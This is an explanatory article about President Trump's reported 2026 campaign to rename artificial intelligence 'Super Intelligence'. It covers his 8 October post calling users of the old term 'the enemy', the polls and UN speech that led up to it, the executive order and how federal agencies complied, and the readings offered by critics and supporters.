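# Trump's October 2026 statement that anyone using the term "artificial intelligence" is "the enemy"

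## How did Trump come to rename artificial intelligence?

On 8 October 2026 President Donald Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" "Super Intelligence" had been the US government's official term for nine days. Congress has written "artificial intelligence", a term that dates from 1955, into federal law.

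### The old name and its legal meaning

In August 1955 John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed a summer research project on what they called artificial intelligence. The workshop was held at Dartmouth in July and August 1956, and most histories of the field begin with it. McCarthy coined the phrase. According to Comic Sands' *Trump Dragged After Offering Mind-Numbing Name Change For AI* (2026), he chose it to distinguish the new field from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback founded by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Comic Sands is an entertainment site, not an authority on the history of computing, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, also traces the name to McCarthy and the 1955 proposal.

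The four men started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so exactly that a machine could simulate it. Seventy-one years later, Stanciuc reports, the White House objected to much the same idea, complaining in its fact sheet on the renaming that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

Congress defined "artificial intelligence" in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The statutory notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* date the act to 1 January 2021, in the last weeks of Trump's first term. Under 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), the term covers machine-based systems that can serve "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. The definition says these systems use input from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn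 those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options for information or action. It sets no minimum level of ability, so both a spam filter that learns and the most capable chatbot can qualify.

Trump's two-word name is separate from the older, one-word technical term "superintelligence," which means an intellect that greatly surpasses the best human minds in almost every field.

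### The July 2025 summit

Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" was on record more than a year before the renaming. On 23 July 2025 he spoke at the Winning the AI Race summit in the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington, where he signed three executive orders: one to speed up permits for data centres, one to promote exports of American AI, and one against what he called "woke" AI. (The date comes from the export order, which AGORA's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) lists under that day.)

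The Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit* reports that Trump told the audience everyone around the globe was talking about artificial intelligence, and said, "I find that too artificial. I can't stand it." He added that he didn't like anything artificial and asked whether somebody could straighten it out. He then said, "We should change the name," and added, "I actually mean that."

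In the Examiner's account, Trump offered no replacement name. He objected to the term as a matter of taste and did not claim that it misdescribed the technology. He also kept using the initials, telling the same audience that America had started "the AI race" and would win it.

### The first two ballots

Fourteen months later, on 19 September 2026, Trump wrote on Truth Social that many people thought the words "artificial intelligence" were "inaccurate, and very ineloquent". He proposed three names that he considered more elegant and accurate: Superior Intelligence, Extreme Intelligence and Supreme Intelligence. He asked his followers to vote on them there and on X.

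Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) reports that "superior" won on both platforms, with 41% of more than 64,000 votes on Truth Social and 41.5% of more than 226,000 on X. "Extreme" came second on Truth Social with 38%, ahead of "supreme" with 21%, while "supreme" came second on X with 30.7%, ahead of "extreme" with 27.8%.

The next day Trump removed "supreme" from the ballot, writing that it was "losing badly to both" of the others, "probably because of its relationship to the Supreme Court". That was true only of the Truth Social vote. Across the two platforms combined, "extreme" led "supreme" by roughly 87,000 votes to 83,000, though the count may have been different when he wrote. A run-off between "superior" and "extreme" followed, which El Universal's *Trump mantiene encuesta sobre cambio de nombre de "inteligencia artificial"* (2026)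 also describes, and "superior" led again on both platforms. "Super" had not yet been an option.

### The speech at the United Nations

Trump announced the name "super intelligence" on Tuesday 22 September, in his address to the UN General Assembly in New York. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reports that the speech lasted 37 minutes and that its other subjects included Iran and Ukraine. Less than an hour earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had opened the session by calling for more oversight of AI and demanding that killer robots have no place in the future.

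Trump told the delegates that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake", according to the transcription published that afternoon in Walker's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026). He said that all United States documents, "and hopefully the world's", would from then on use "the much more accurate term 'super'", adding a claim about accuracy to his old complaint about how the word sounded. A week later, at a press conference with technology executives, he said "The other word is a fake word" and then called it "not an appropriate word", according to The New World's *Trump officially renames AI 'super intelligence'... because it 'sounds much better'* (2026).

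In the speech, Trump tied the new name to a policy. He rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology and promised to encourage it rather than restrain it, though he also said "we have to be careful". He described a race with China in which "whoever wins super intelligence wins". *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports TechRadar writer Lance Ulanoff's view that the opposition to regulation was the real message and the name was a distraction.

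Trump's exact wording is a little uncertain. Stan looked for an official White House transcript on the day of the announcement and found none, and news outlets' own transcriptions differ in places, though they agree on the announcement. They also show Trump using the old name. In the version quoted in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026), he refers to "the artificial intelligence being spoken of so much" and immediately renames it. The leaders who followed him to the podium kept saying "artificial intelligence".

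It was also unclear that day whether Trump had put anything in writing. According to the headline of Walker's article, he had ordered the change, but the Associated Press reported that it could not tell whether an order existed. Walker also could not establish whether he was referring to the older idea of superintelligence. She asked the White House, which did not immediately reply.

### The third ballot

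Trump also held a vote on Truth Social between "super" and "superior". Stanciuc reports that "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The voters were people who follow Trump and chose to take part, so the result doesn't show what Americans in general prefer.

| Ballot | Names on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2026 | Superior, Extreme, Supreme | "Superior" first on Truth Social and X |
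| 20 September 2026 | Superior, Extreme | "Superior" ahead on Truth Social and X |
| No later than 22 September 2026 | Super, Superior | "Super" first on Truth Social, with 65% |

Reports disagree about when this last vote took place. Stanciuc, writing on 30 September, puts it after the UN speech. On the day of the speech, the New Republic reported that "super intelligence" had already won a poll by 30 percent, and the Washington Times reported that "super intelligence" had not been one of the options. Both statements can be true because there were three ballots, though The Stochastic Parrot's *Did "Super Intelligence" Win the Poll* (2026), a comparison of news stories on a machine-run website, treats them as incompatible. The options in the Washington Times story were superior, extreme and supreme, which match the ballot of 19 September. The New Republic described a choice between "super"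 and "superior", and its 30-point margin is the difference between 65% and 35%.

The comparison went online at 6:28 pm New York time on 22 September and already quoted the New Republic's result, so Trump must have opened the third ballot by that day. The Straits Times had reported the speech by 12:49 pm. Stanciuc's sequence can therefore be right only if Trump posted the ballot soon after speaking and the New Republic picked up the result within a few hours, which is quite possible. Walker's article, published at 2:09 pm, mentions several polls and a victory for "superior" but none for "super". This is weak evidence that the last vote was new or had not yet begun, though she may have missed it.

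It is therefore still unclear whether the speech or the vote came first on 22 September. If the speech came first, Trump's followers were approving a name he had already announced to the General Assembly. If the vote came first, then at most two days after the run-off he took up a name that had beaten the winner of his two earlier ballots.

### The political setting

Trump pushed for a new name when the technology had become a political problem. Walker places the campaign in the context of protests over data centres and fears about jobs, which intensified after researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, warned that they did not fully understand how their systems were becoming more capable. One researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity above 10%. Days before the UN speech, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told senators that Congress had about a year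 to act. On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, and at the UN he likened the people who voiced them to those who had warned about global warming.

Midterm elections for Congress were due on 3 November, and Republicans were already in difficulty over the economy. *Trump posts AI superhero memes* (Boak, 2026) reported low approval of Trump's handling of it and petrol at $4.15 a gallon. According to Walker, advisers had warned that public distrust of AI could also lose the party votes. Around the time of the signing, Trump promised what he called a dividend to people living near the new data centres. The more flattering name was plausibly meant to help with the same voters, but that is an inference from the timing. Trump's stated reasons were that "artificial" sounded wrong and that "super" was more accurate.

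On 29 September 2026, a week after the speech, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directed federal agencies to adopt the new name.

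## What did Trump write on 8 October, and how was it interpreted?

In a single-sentence post, Trump wrote that the White House considers anyone who uses the term "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" He called "Super Intelligence" the "highly accepted new and more accurate term" and signed the post "President DONALD J. TRUMP".

Trump wrote the post on Thursday 8 October 2026. It is easy to misdate by a day because Stanciuc's *Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence' is 'the enemy'* (2026) appeared on the technology site The Next Web on 9 October, though it refers to "yesterday's post". Raw Story's *'What has happened to you?'* (2026) was online by 1:38 pm Washington time on the 8th, and Scribner's *Trump: Anyone saying "AI" is "THE ENEMY!"* (2026) followed on Axios eight minutes later.

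### What the sentence claims

Trump wrote in the name of the White House, rather than writing "I consider", and signed with his title, so on its face the sentence reports the position of an institution. Scribner found that AI.gov, the administration's site about the technology, used "AI" that day. The page of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy used "artificial intelligence", so the post, read literally, counted that office as an enemy.

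Trump used the full phrase "artificial intelligence", not the abbreviation. Axios shortened it to "AI" in its headline, as did MobileSyrup's *Trump declares anyone saying AI is 'the enemy'* (2026). The shorter version applies to almost everyone who talks about the subject, since few people use the full phrase often. It also leaves out the word Trump disliked, "artificial". At the July 2025 summit he complained about that word but went on talking about "the AI race". He soon objected to the abbreviation too. On 28 November, according to Mollman in *Fox News' Brit Hume Rebukes Trump Over Demand to Rename AI*, he accused Fox News and the Wall Street Journal of going out of their way to use "AI".

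The sentence also makes two factual claims, that the new term is "highly accepted" and that it is "more accurate". Whether it is more accurate depends on what "super intelligence" means, which a later section discusses. The claim about acceptance was an overstatement. By 8 October the State Department had told diplomats, and the Justice Department its staff, to use the new name. Elon Musk had said his company's AI unit would become SpaceXSI, and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos had told Fox News he liked "SI". The support Trump could point to therefore came from his own administration, which he had ordered to comply, and from a few very rich men. Stanciuc also notes that "superintelligence" already had another meaning in the technology industry. On 27 October Trump put the claim more carefully, calling the new term the name that "virtually everyone else is using, or soon will be", according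 to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026), a summary of another outlet's reporting.

In the post, Trump names no target, no penalty and no reason for treating anyone as an enemy. Headline writers supplied a target. Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026) described the enemy as "critics". The New American, a right-wing magazine, used "AI holdouts", and an anti-Trump newsletter used Americans who disagree with him. All three descriptions suggest people who refuse the new name or oppose Trump, but his word "anyone" is broader. It covers a newspaper that has decided not to change its style guide, but also a computer scientist who has used the term out of habit for thirty years and a Trump voter who has never heard of the order.

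### No explanation followed

Scribner asked the White House for comment the same day and got no answer. De La Garza (2026) noted that day, in *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House*, that the post gave no further explanation. Neither Trump nor his press secretary appears to have explained the word "enemy" since.

Trump returned to the name in two posts on 28 November, which Mollman quotes. In one he wrote that "super intelligence" was far more accurate, and in the other he complained that the Fox News host Shannon Bream was using the old term. In the quoted passages, he gives a reason for preferring the new name, but he doesn't repeat the word "enemy" or explain who counts as one or what happens to them.

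It is also unclear what prompted the 8 October post, since the coverage of that day and the next names no trigger. Trump's later outbursts had obvious ones. In October it was the Journal's continued use of the old term, and in November it was a programme on which, he complained, Bream repeatedly said "artificial". He may have read or watched something similar on the morning of the 8th. He may also have been reacting to the government's own use of the old term. Newsroom America reports that the Pentagon used it to announce an initiative called Project Meridian a day after the order, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "AI" in an interview on 3 October. Nothing connects either event to the post, though, and Trump could have complained to the Pentagon directly.

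### Did anyone suffer for using the old term?

As of early December, no one is publicly known to have lost a job, a contract or a White House pass for saying "artificial intelligence". The September order set no penalty, and the post added none.

Plenty of people could have been treated as "the enemy". Hegseth was still Defense Secretary a month after his interview. Executives of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which all have a lot to lose in Washington, said "AI" on third-quarter earnings calls, according to a CNBC analysis cited by Newsroom America. Bream kept saying "AI" on 29 November, the day after Trump singled her out. Brit Hume, Fox's chief political analyst, and Charles Gasparino of Fox Business criticised Trump's remarks on X, and Gasparino wrote that he looked forward to breaking any rule against the term.

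Trump came closest to announcing a sanction in the post about Bream, where he wrote that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory". He did not say for whom, or how the SEC would enforce it. Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026) points out that the SEC regulates the stock and bond markets and has little or no power over broadcasters, so it was an odd body to invoke against a television host. Faisal (2026), in *Trump Says SEC Will Make 'Super Intelligence' Mandatory in Place of 'AI'*, took Trump to mean a rule for companies that sell shares to the public, which would make more sense. Faisal added that no rule existed on 29 November and that a binding one would need a long rulemaking process. On 1 December, Global Rift's *Newspeak in 2026* (2026) still listed SEC requirements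 among the things to watch for.

The White House has penalised a news organisation over terminology before. On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed the "Gulf of America". About three weeks later, the White House restricted the Associated Press's access to some presidential events because the agency kept writing "Gulf of Mexico". Nine weeks after the order on "super intelligence", no news organisation had faced a comparable penalty over the new term.

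This is good evidence against open, announced punishment, but it doesn't rule out quieter kinds. An official can pass over a bidder for using the wrong word without recording the reason, and the bidder may never find out. Someone who changes vocabulary as a precaution would also have no punishment to report. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for its detention facilities, and a firm that wants the work will probably copy the phrase into its proposal whether or not it feels threatened.

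### What Trump's followers wrote back

Some of the first objections came from self-described Trump supporters. Raw Story collected a handful of their Truth Social replies within hours of the post. A user called JusticeGirl, who wrote that she was a Christian and had voted for him, replied, "I am not 'the enemy,' Mr. President." She compared the accusation to a charge of treason over a trivial change of name, and called the new name "lipstick on a pig" because she thought the technology was dangerous and needed regulation at once. Another user, CoreFocusCoach, politely asked how the statement differed from compelled speech, meaning a government requirement to say particular words. Patriot Dave thought there were more important things to deal with. A veteran named John asked whether Trump was trying to lose the midterms, which were 26 days away.

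One reply was more awkward for Trump than the rest. Its writer pointed out that Truth Social's own search function is labelled "AI".

That afternoon, hcmama (2026) started a thread linking to the post on Free Republic, a long-running conservative forum. The keywords on the thread, *Trump: Anyone using the term artificial intelligence is 'the enemy'*, include "stillai", "alwaysai" and "2026wipeout".

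The replies show that some people who counted themselves on Trump's side took the word "enemy" to include them, which is its literal meaning in his sentence. They don't measure opinion among Trump's voters, because people who are indifferent to a post mostly don't reply to it. Raw Story is also hostile to Trump and picked the replies that suited a headline about "MAGA fans" in revolt. It didn't report how many replies approved.

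### A joke or an exaggeration

One of the followers, SjSeef, hoped the post was "said in jest" and begged Trump to confirm it was a joke. This was more a wish than an interpretation, and no official or commentator seems to have defended the post as humour. The idea is still worth considering because much of the evidence fits a milder version, in which Trump was exaggerating.

Trump often uses the word "enemy" in his posts, so he may have meant little more by it on 8 October than that he was annoyed. In another post, archived by the US Press Freedom Tracker, he called The New York Times "A TRUE ENEMY OF THE PEOPLE" and a serious threat to national security, and demanded that its behaviour be "dealt with and stopped". He made no demand in the 8 October post and never followed up the accusation, and no known punishment resulted from it.

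Trump may have been exaggerating about the enemy and still been entirely serious about the name. He had signed an executive order on the name nine days earlier, and within two months he was threatening first a rule that went beyond the order and then a mandate from the SEC. These actions make SjSeef's reading of the post as a joke less likely. The anti-Trump newsletter What Did Trump Do Today? (2026) argued in *Trump Has a New Name for Americans Who Disagree With Him*, published on the day of the post, that readers should consider its source, since the demand for "linguistic obedience" did not come from an anonymous internet troll. The point is fair, because readers can ignore a stranger's hyperbole but cannot be sure which of a president's remarks his officials will act on.

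### A test of loyalty

The newsletter's phrase leads to a more serious reading, that the word matters to Trump mainly as a way to find out who will say it. MIT Technology Review argued this on 2 November, in an article on who was "falling in line" with what it called a loyalty test. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review reports on "reverse game theory" for AI control* (2026) summarizes the argument: people who use the new term signal allegiance to the administration, and people who don't become targets for attack. The magazine was writing about the renaming as a whole, and warned that the term could become such a test. Its main evidence was the treatment of the Associated Press.

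The post of 8 October fits the argument better than anything else Trump had written about the name. Until then he had praised the new term and mocked the old one, but now he was sorting people by which one they used. An arbitrary word even works better as a test, because nobody would have adopted this one so quickly without being pushed to.

But nobody seems to have been enforcing the term as a loyalty test. The White House's own pages failed to use it consistently on the day. Hegseth's Pentagon also failed the test, as did Newsmax, a television channel friendly to Trump, which was not using the term either, according to MIT Technology Review. Musk, one of the new name's most prominent adopters, still mixed the two. The motives of those who did adopt it are hard to judge. Bezos said he liked "SI" because "artificial" is "not a very flattering thing", which could be flattery of Trump or simply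 the view of a man with AI products to sell. The loyalty reading will look prescient if the administration starts to reward people who use the term and shut out those who don't, but so far there is little sign that the White House has done this.

Global Rift, a small outlet, took the argument further on 1 December, in response to the order and to Trump's remarks about Bream. It compared the campaign to Newspeak, the official language in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, whose purpose, one of its compilers explains, is to "narrow the range of thought". On this view, giving all existing software of this kind the name for a hypothetical machine that outthinks everyone does harm by making it harder to say that the software is not yet such a machine. Global Rift also noted that in January 2025 Trump had signed an order declaring government censorship incompatible with a free society.

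The comparison to Newspeak is overdrawn, as Global Rift partly concedes. It accepts that governments routinely decide their own terminology and that the United States is not Orwell's Oceania, citing Bream's next broadcast as proof. Newspeak removes old words, but "artificial intelligence" remains in federal law and most of the press, and it was still on the White House's website on 8 October.

### Intimidation of critics and the press

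Criticism also came from Trump's right. *Trump Declares AI Holdouts "THE ENEMY" As Washington Targets Tech Critics* (Kyrylenko, 2026), written on 9 October for The New American, discussed the post alongside the government's treatment of people who oppose AI. The New American is the magazine of the John Birch Society, a group well to the right of most Republicans. Kyrylenko acknowledged that Trump sees AI as an economic and national security imperative, but argued that ambitions for a technology do not override constitutional rights.

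The phrase "targets tech critics" refers to events in September. In *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*, Hampton (2026) reports that on 14 September Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China, and warned "Traitors" and "Leakers", among others, to beware. Two days later the Justice Department publicly reminded people that anyone who acts as an agent of a foreign power in public activities, including demonstrations, must register with the government or face up to five years in prison. In June Senator Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had asked the department to investigate foreign influence behind the opposition to data centres.

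Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, argued on 23 September that the warning's real targets were ordinary people with ordinary worries. The timing partly supports this. His summary of the warning is less reliable. He says it applies to anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals, but the text Hampton quotes applies only to people who act as that power's agent. The warning named nobody, did not mention AI and affirmed the right to protest.

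The post identifies enemies by the term they use, not by their opinions of the technology, although "the enemy" was bound to sound like a repeat of "traitors" three and a half weeks earlier. Under its terms, an investor who adores the technology is an enemy if they call it artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building a superintelligence could kill everyone, have for years used a term close to the one Trump prefers. The post was therefore poorly suited to frightening critics of AI, if that was Trump's aim.

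This reading fits the press better, since news outlets use the old term every day and Trump later attacked the Journal (in October) and Fox (in November) by name. Even so, the visible effect on the press was slight. Bream said on her next broadcast that it might be called "AI, super intelligence, whatever it is", but otherwise continued as before.

### A branding campaign

In *Donald Trump's rebranding of AI is doomed from the start* (Irish Times, 24 November), Linehan (2026) treated the affair as a rebranding that would fail because such campaigns always come second to how people choose to speak. JusticeGirl's remark about lipstick also treats it as a rebranding. There is good evidence for this reading. Trump chose the new name through a series of votes, and he had complained from the beginning that the old one sounded bad. Data centres were also unpopular. Hampton cites a 2026 Gallup survey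 in which 71% of Americans, and 63% of Republicans, opposed one in their area. The reading does not depend on anyone being punished, so the lack of known punishments does not count against it.

Jason Blazakis quoted the post on 15 October in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*. He argued that more than a name was at stake and that Trump had entered a debate about whether the technology leads to utopia or to ruin. Investors such as Marc Andreessen expect growth and scientific discovery from ever more capable machines. Yudkowsky, Soares and others expect that people will lose control of them, and Blazakis observes that to this camp the word "superintelligence" suggests doomsday. This is a problem for the brand, because a government that wants to calm the public has borrowed the term that the most frightened people in the field use for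 what they fear. A week before the post, the conservative Catholic writer Eric Sammons had written in *No, It's Not "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that Trump's habit of renaming things is usually relatively harmless but that this case could do wide-ranging harm.

Branding explains the renaming campaign better than it explains the post. Companies that rename a product do not usually call customers who use the old name the enemy, and the followers who replied to Trump were the people most likely to adopt the new one. The post also failed as publicity. Salon used "super intelligence" in its headline, but Axios, The Next Web, MobileSyrup and The New American all used the old name in theirs.

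## What did the September order require, and did federal agencies follow it?

The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they would have written "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". It applies to what agencies write from now on, changes no laws, and carries no penalty. By 20 October the State and Justice Departments had told their staffs to comply. In early December officials were mostly doing so, but some prominent federal web pages still used both names.

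### Who has to use the new name, and where

The White House published the official text of the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), online at 5:17 pm Washington time on 29 September, and its *Fact Sheet* (2026) four minutes later. The same day, leaders of AI companies signed a voluntary accord that is easy to confuse with the order. Stanciuc describes a page signed by Trump and six technology executives, apparently taking it for part of the order. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats the accord as separate, which is surely right, since an executive order needs only the president's signature.

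The order's instruction applies to executive departments and agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2 October 2026). It does not apply to Congress, the courts, state governments, companies or private citizens. Within the executive branch, it covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and "other non-statutory materials", which takes in nearly everything an agency writes apart from the law itself. Agencies have to use the new name, so Compton's description of it as the government's "preferred term" is too mild.

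Agencies have to use the new name "to the maximum extent permitted by law". A president can tell subordinates how to write but cannot amend an act of Congress by executive order, so the exception is where a statute has already fixed the words. The order still covers most of what the public sees, because hardly any law dictates the vocabulary of a press release, a speech or a web page. Stanciuc took the "permitted by law" wording as a sign that the order might not reach very far, which is true of legal texts.

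Congress has set some names by statute, as well as definitions. It established the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee under that name, and *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* refers to it. Agencies cannot rename the committee, though they can call its subject SI when writing about it.

### A new name with the old definition

The order defines Super Intelligence as "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in the statutory definition, according to the text quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Trump thus renamed an existing category. By 30 September, the term "Super Intelligence" in federal press releases covered everything that federal law had defined as artificial intelligence on 28 September, including quite modest software.

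This was the safe choice for a drafter, because agencies do not have to decide whether a particular system is intelligent enough to qualify for the new name, and no programme gains or loses legal authority. Wiley also says that the order changes federal terminology, but that federal law will cover the same range of technologies until Congress amends the statutes.

The order defines SI by reference to "artificial intelligence", the term it replaces, so anyone who wants to know exactly what the government means by SI has to look up the old term. Stanciuc reports that, where the rule applies, the government will no longer recognise the old words. This can only refer to usage, because the order's own definition would be meaningless if the old words had lost their legal effect.

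### What stays the same

The order does not change the wording of existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants, earlier presidential actions or other previously issued documents. An agency may change some of these later through its ordinary procedures. Wiley describes the new rule as prospective.

The order is less clear about old web pages. It requires websites to use the new name but doesn't require changes to previously issued documents, and a page that an agency posted in 2024 and never took down arguably falls under both rules. The agency could reasonably update the page or leave it alone, and some of the old terms that reporters have since found on federal sites may be on pages like this.

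The order carries no penalty, as Scribner noted on 8 October, so in practice it works like any other instruction from an employer. An agency head who ignored it would risk annoying the president, who can dismiss most agency heads. Agency heads can in turn instruct their staff.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency publishes a web page in November 2026 about software that checks grant applications for mistakes. The agency bought the software in 2024 under a contract for "Artificial Intelligence Services", and the page quotes the statutory definition so readers know what kind of system it is.

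| Text | Wording before the order | Wording after the order |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's own sentences on the new page | "We use artificial intelligence (AI) to find mistakes" | "We use Super Intelligence (SI) to find mistakes" |
| The title of the 2024 contract | "Artificial Intelligence Services" | No change |
| The statute that the page quotes | "artificial intelligence" | No change |

The agency uses the new name in its own sentences because they are a new public communication. It leaves the contract's title unchanged because it signed the contract before the order. It also quotes the statute as written, because only Congress can change the wording and inserting the new name would misquote the law.

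A page that follows the order will therefore contain both names for the same software. A reader who doesn't know about the order might well think the agency had bought artificial intelligence and then upgraded to something better. Finding "AI" on a federal page is also not enough to show that the agency disobeyed. That depends on whether the agency was writing in its own words, and when.

If the agency replaces the contract in 2027, its request for bids will probably say "SI", though it would be buying the same kind of product as before. Wiley expects the term to spread to solicitations, guidance and procurement documents, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement's request for "SI-powered" surveillance fits that forecast. A careful contracting officer would add a reference to section 9401(3), because a bidder who knows the older technical meaning of "superintelligence" might otherwise think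 the agency wanted a machine smarter than every human expert.

### The legal definition due on 28 November

The borrowed definition was meant to be temporary. The order directs Michael Kratsios, the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, to propose legislative language establishing a federal definition of SI, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. He must also recommend to the president any other steps needed to put the definition into use across the executive branch. He is to consult other agency heads as appropriate. Stanciuc reports that Kratsios had 60 days, and that his task included considering whether the new definition should replace the statutory one.

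The 60-day deadline, counted from 29 September, fell on Saturday 28 November. As of 6 December, there appears to be no public report that Kratsios delivered the proposal. He may have missed the deadline, which is common with executive orders, or submitted the proposal privately, since his recommendations go to the president first. On 6 December Giella still explained the term by quoting the September order, which is weak evidence that nothing had replaced it. Trump's two posts about the name on 28 November, as quoted in the press, did not mention the definition.

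The legal change is difficult to draft. Kratsios could keep the existing definition and propose only a new label. Congress could then replace the term in each statute without changing anyone's legal position, but the United States Code would apply the name Super Intelligence to software such as spam filters. Or he could reserve the name for the most capable systems. That would bring the law closer to the technology industry's usage, but it would exclude most of the software that agencies use. Agencies would need another name for that software, presumably the old one, so replacing the old term with the new one, as Trump ordered in September, would be wrong in most cases.

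Wiley looks for clues in a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He said that advances in SI offered large opportunities for economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and he argued against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. He also described American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and giving law enforcement tools against harmful uses. The firm thinks these points will likely form the basis of the proposal. They may well shape the policy around it, but they help little in defining SI, because none of them bears on which systems count as SI.

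Congress would have to pass whatever Kratsios proposes. Wiley names the laws most likely to need amendment: the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which contains the current definition; the CHIPS and Science Act; and the provisions that authorise research at the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department and standards work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The firm also warns of trouble if federal terms differ from those in international industry standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes, which all say "AI". California's governor had already widened that gap on 30 September by ordering state agencies to keep the old term.

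### Instructions to staff

The first known instruction to federal employees came a week before the order. On 22 September, shortly after Trump's speech to the General Assembly, Michael Drager of the State Department emailed the staff of the Bureau of International Organization Affairs, which runs the American missions to the United Nations and other multilateral bodies. Under the subject line "Change in Nomenclature AI to SI", he asked them to change all references to artificial intelligence "in our documents and positions" and said the bureau would now use "SI" in all remarks and press material. The Associated Press obtained the email the next day, and ABC News published its story as *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026).

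Drager, a deputy assistant secretary, was acting on a speech, since Trump had not yet signed anything. His instruction was blunter than the order that followed, with no exception for legal texts or older documents in the part that the Associated Press quoted. American representatives followed it the next day, using "SI" at the Security Council. But the email went to one bureau, and the Associated Press could not establish whether others had received anything similar. Axios later reported that the State Department had ordered diplomats to use the term, which makes the instruction sound wider than it was at the time.

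NIST was among the first agencies to respond to the order. It develops voluntary standards and risk-management frameworks for AI that many companies use, so its vocabulary matters more than most agencies'. By 2 October, according to Wiley, NIST had posted a notice that it "is working to update its communications" to incorporate the new term. NIST was promising to comply, but in cautious wording, since an agency can incorporate a new term without removing the old one.

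The Justice Department followed on 6 October, two days before the post. In a memo seen by Reuters, the acting deputy attorney general, Trent McCotter, told employees to use the new name in public communications, policy documents and other official records (Goudsward 2026, *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). He repeated the order's phrase about the maximum extent permitted by law and extended the directive to court filings "when appropriate", which the order's list of documents did not include.

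Those two words give government lawyers discretion over which term to use, and they will need it. A prosecutor can describe a defendant's software as Super Intelligence but has to keep "artificial intelligence" when quoting a statute, a contract or the defendant's emails. Judges can keep using whichever term they like. Lawyers who use one term in a brief's argument and the other in its quotations have to explain that both mean the same thing. In many cases, the simplest way to avoid confusing the court will be to decide that the new term isn't appropriate.

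The State Department eventually applied the rule to everyone. On 20 October, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported on an internal cable that covered emails, speeches, websites and official titles. Unlike Drager's email, the cable followed the order's exceptions by preserving legal language and historical records. Anyone whose job title contained "artificial intelligence" would presumably need a new one.

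These accounts are good evidence that two large departments took the order seriously, because the reporters had seen or obtained the instructions and nobody has disputed that they are genuine. Departments that have not appeared in the news may have issued the same instructions without anyone passing them to a journalist, so the accounts tell us little about them.

### The ban that Trump promised in October

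On 27 October, four weeks after signing the order, Trump wrote that "in short order, we will be officially BANNING the term" in "all relevant documents, and everything else". *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"* (Silverman, 2026) opens by saying that he was officially banning the term, but Trump had written only that a ban was coming.

Such a ban would seem to add little. The order already covers almost every new document that an agency writes for itself. Agencies could amend old regulations and contracts, but that would be expensive and would not change their meaning. The president cannot change statutes himself, and it is unclear what "everything else" covers. When Newsweek asked about the post, the White House spokesperson Liz Huston replied that "the federal government should use a name" reflecting the technology's promise. She was describing the existing policy and did not claim any power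 over people outside the government.

No further order on the name appears to have followed by 6 December. Giella's account of the rules that day is based on the September order. Trump may have meant the October post to announce something that his staff never drafted, or he may just have been restating the September order in stronger language.

### What the government has actually written

Nobody appears to have counted how often agencies use each name. A proper count would take a random sample of pages that agencies published after 29 September, exclude quotations, statutory names and older text, and count how many of the rest used the new term. Reporters have done only a handful of spot checks, and they are drawn to contradictions. These checks can show that the old name is still used in particular places, but not how common it is.

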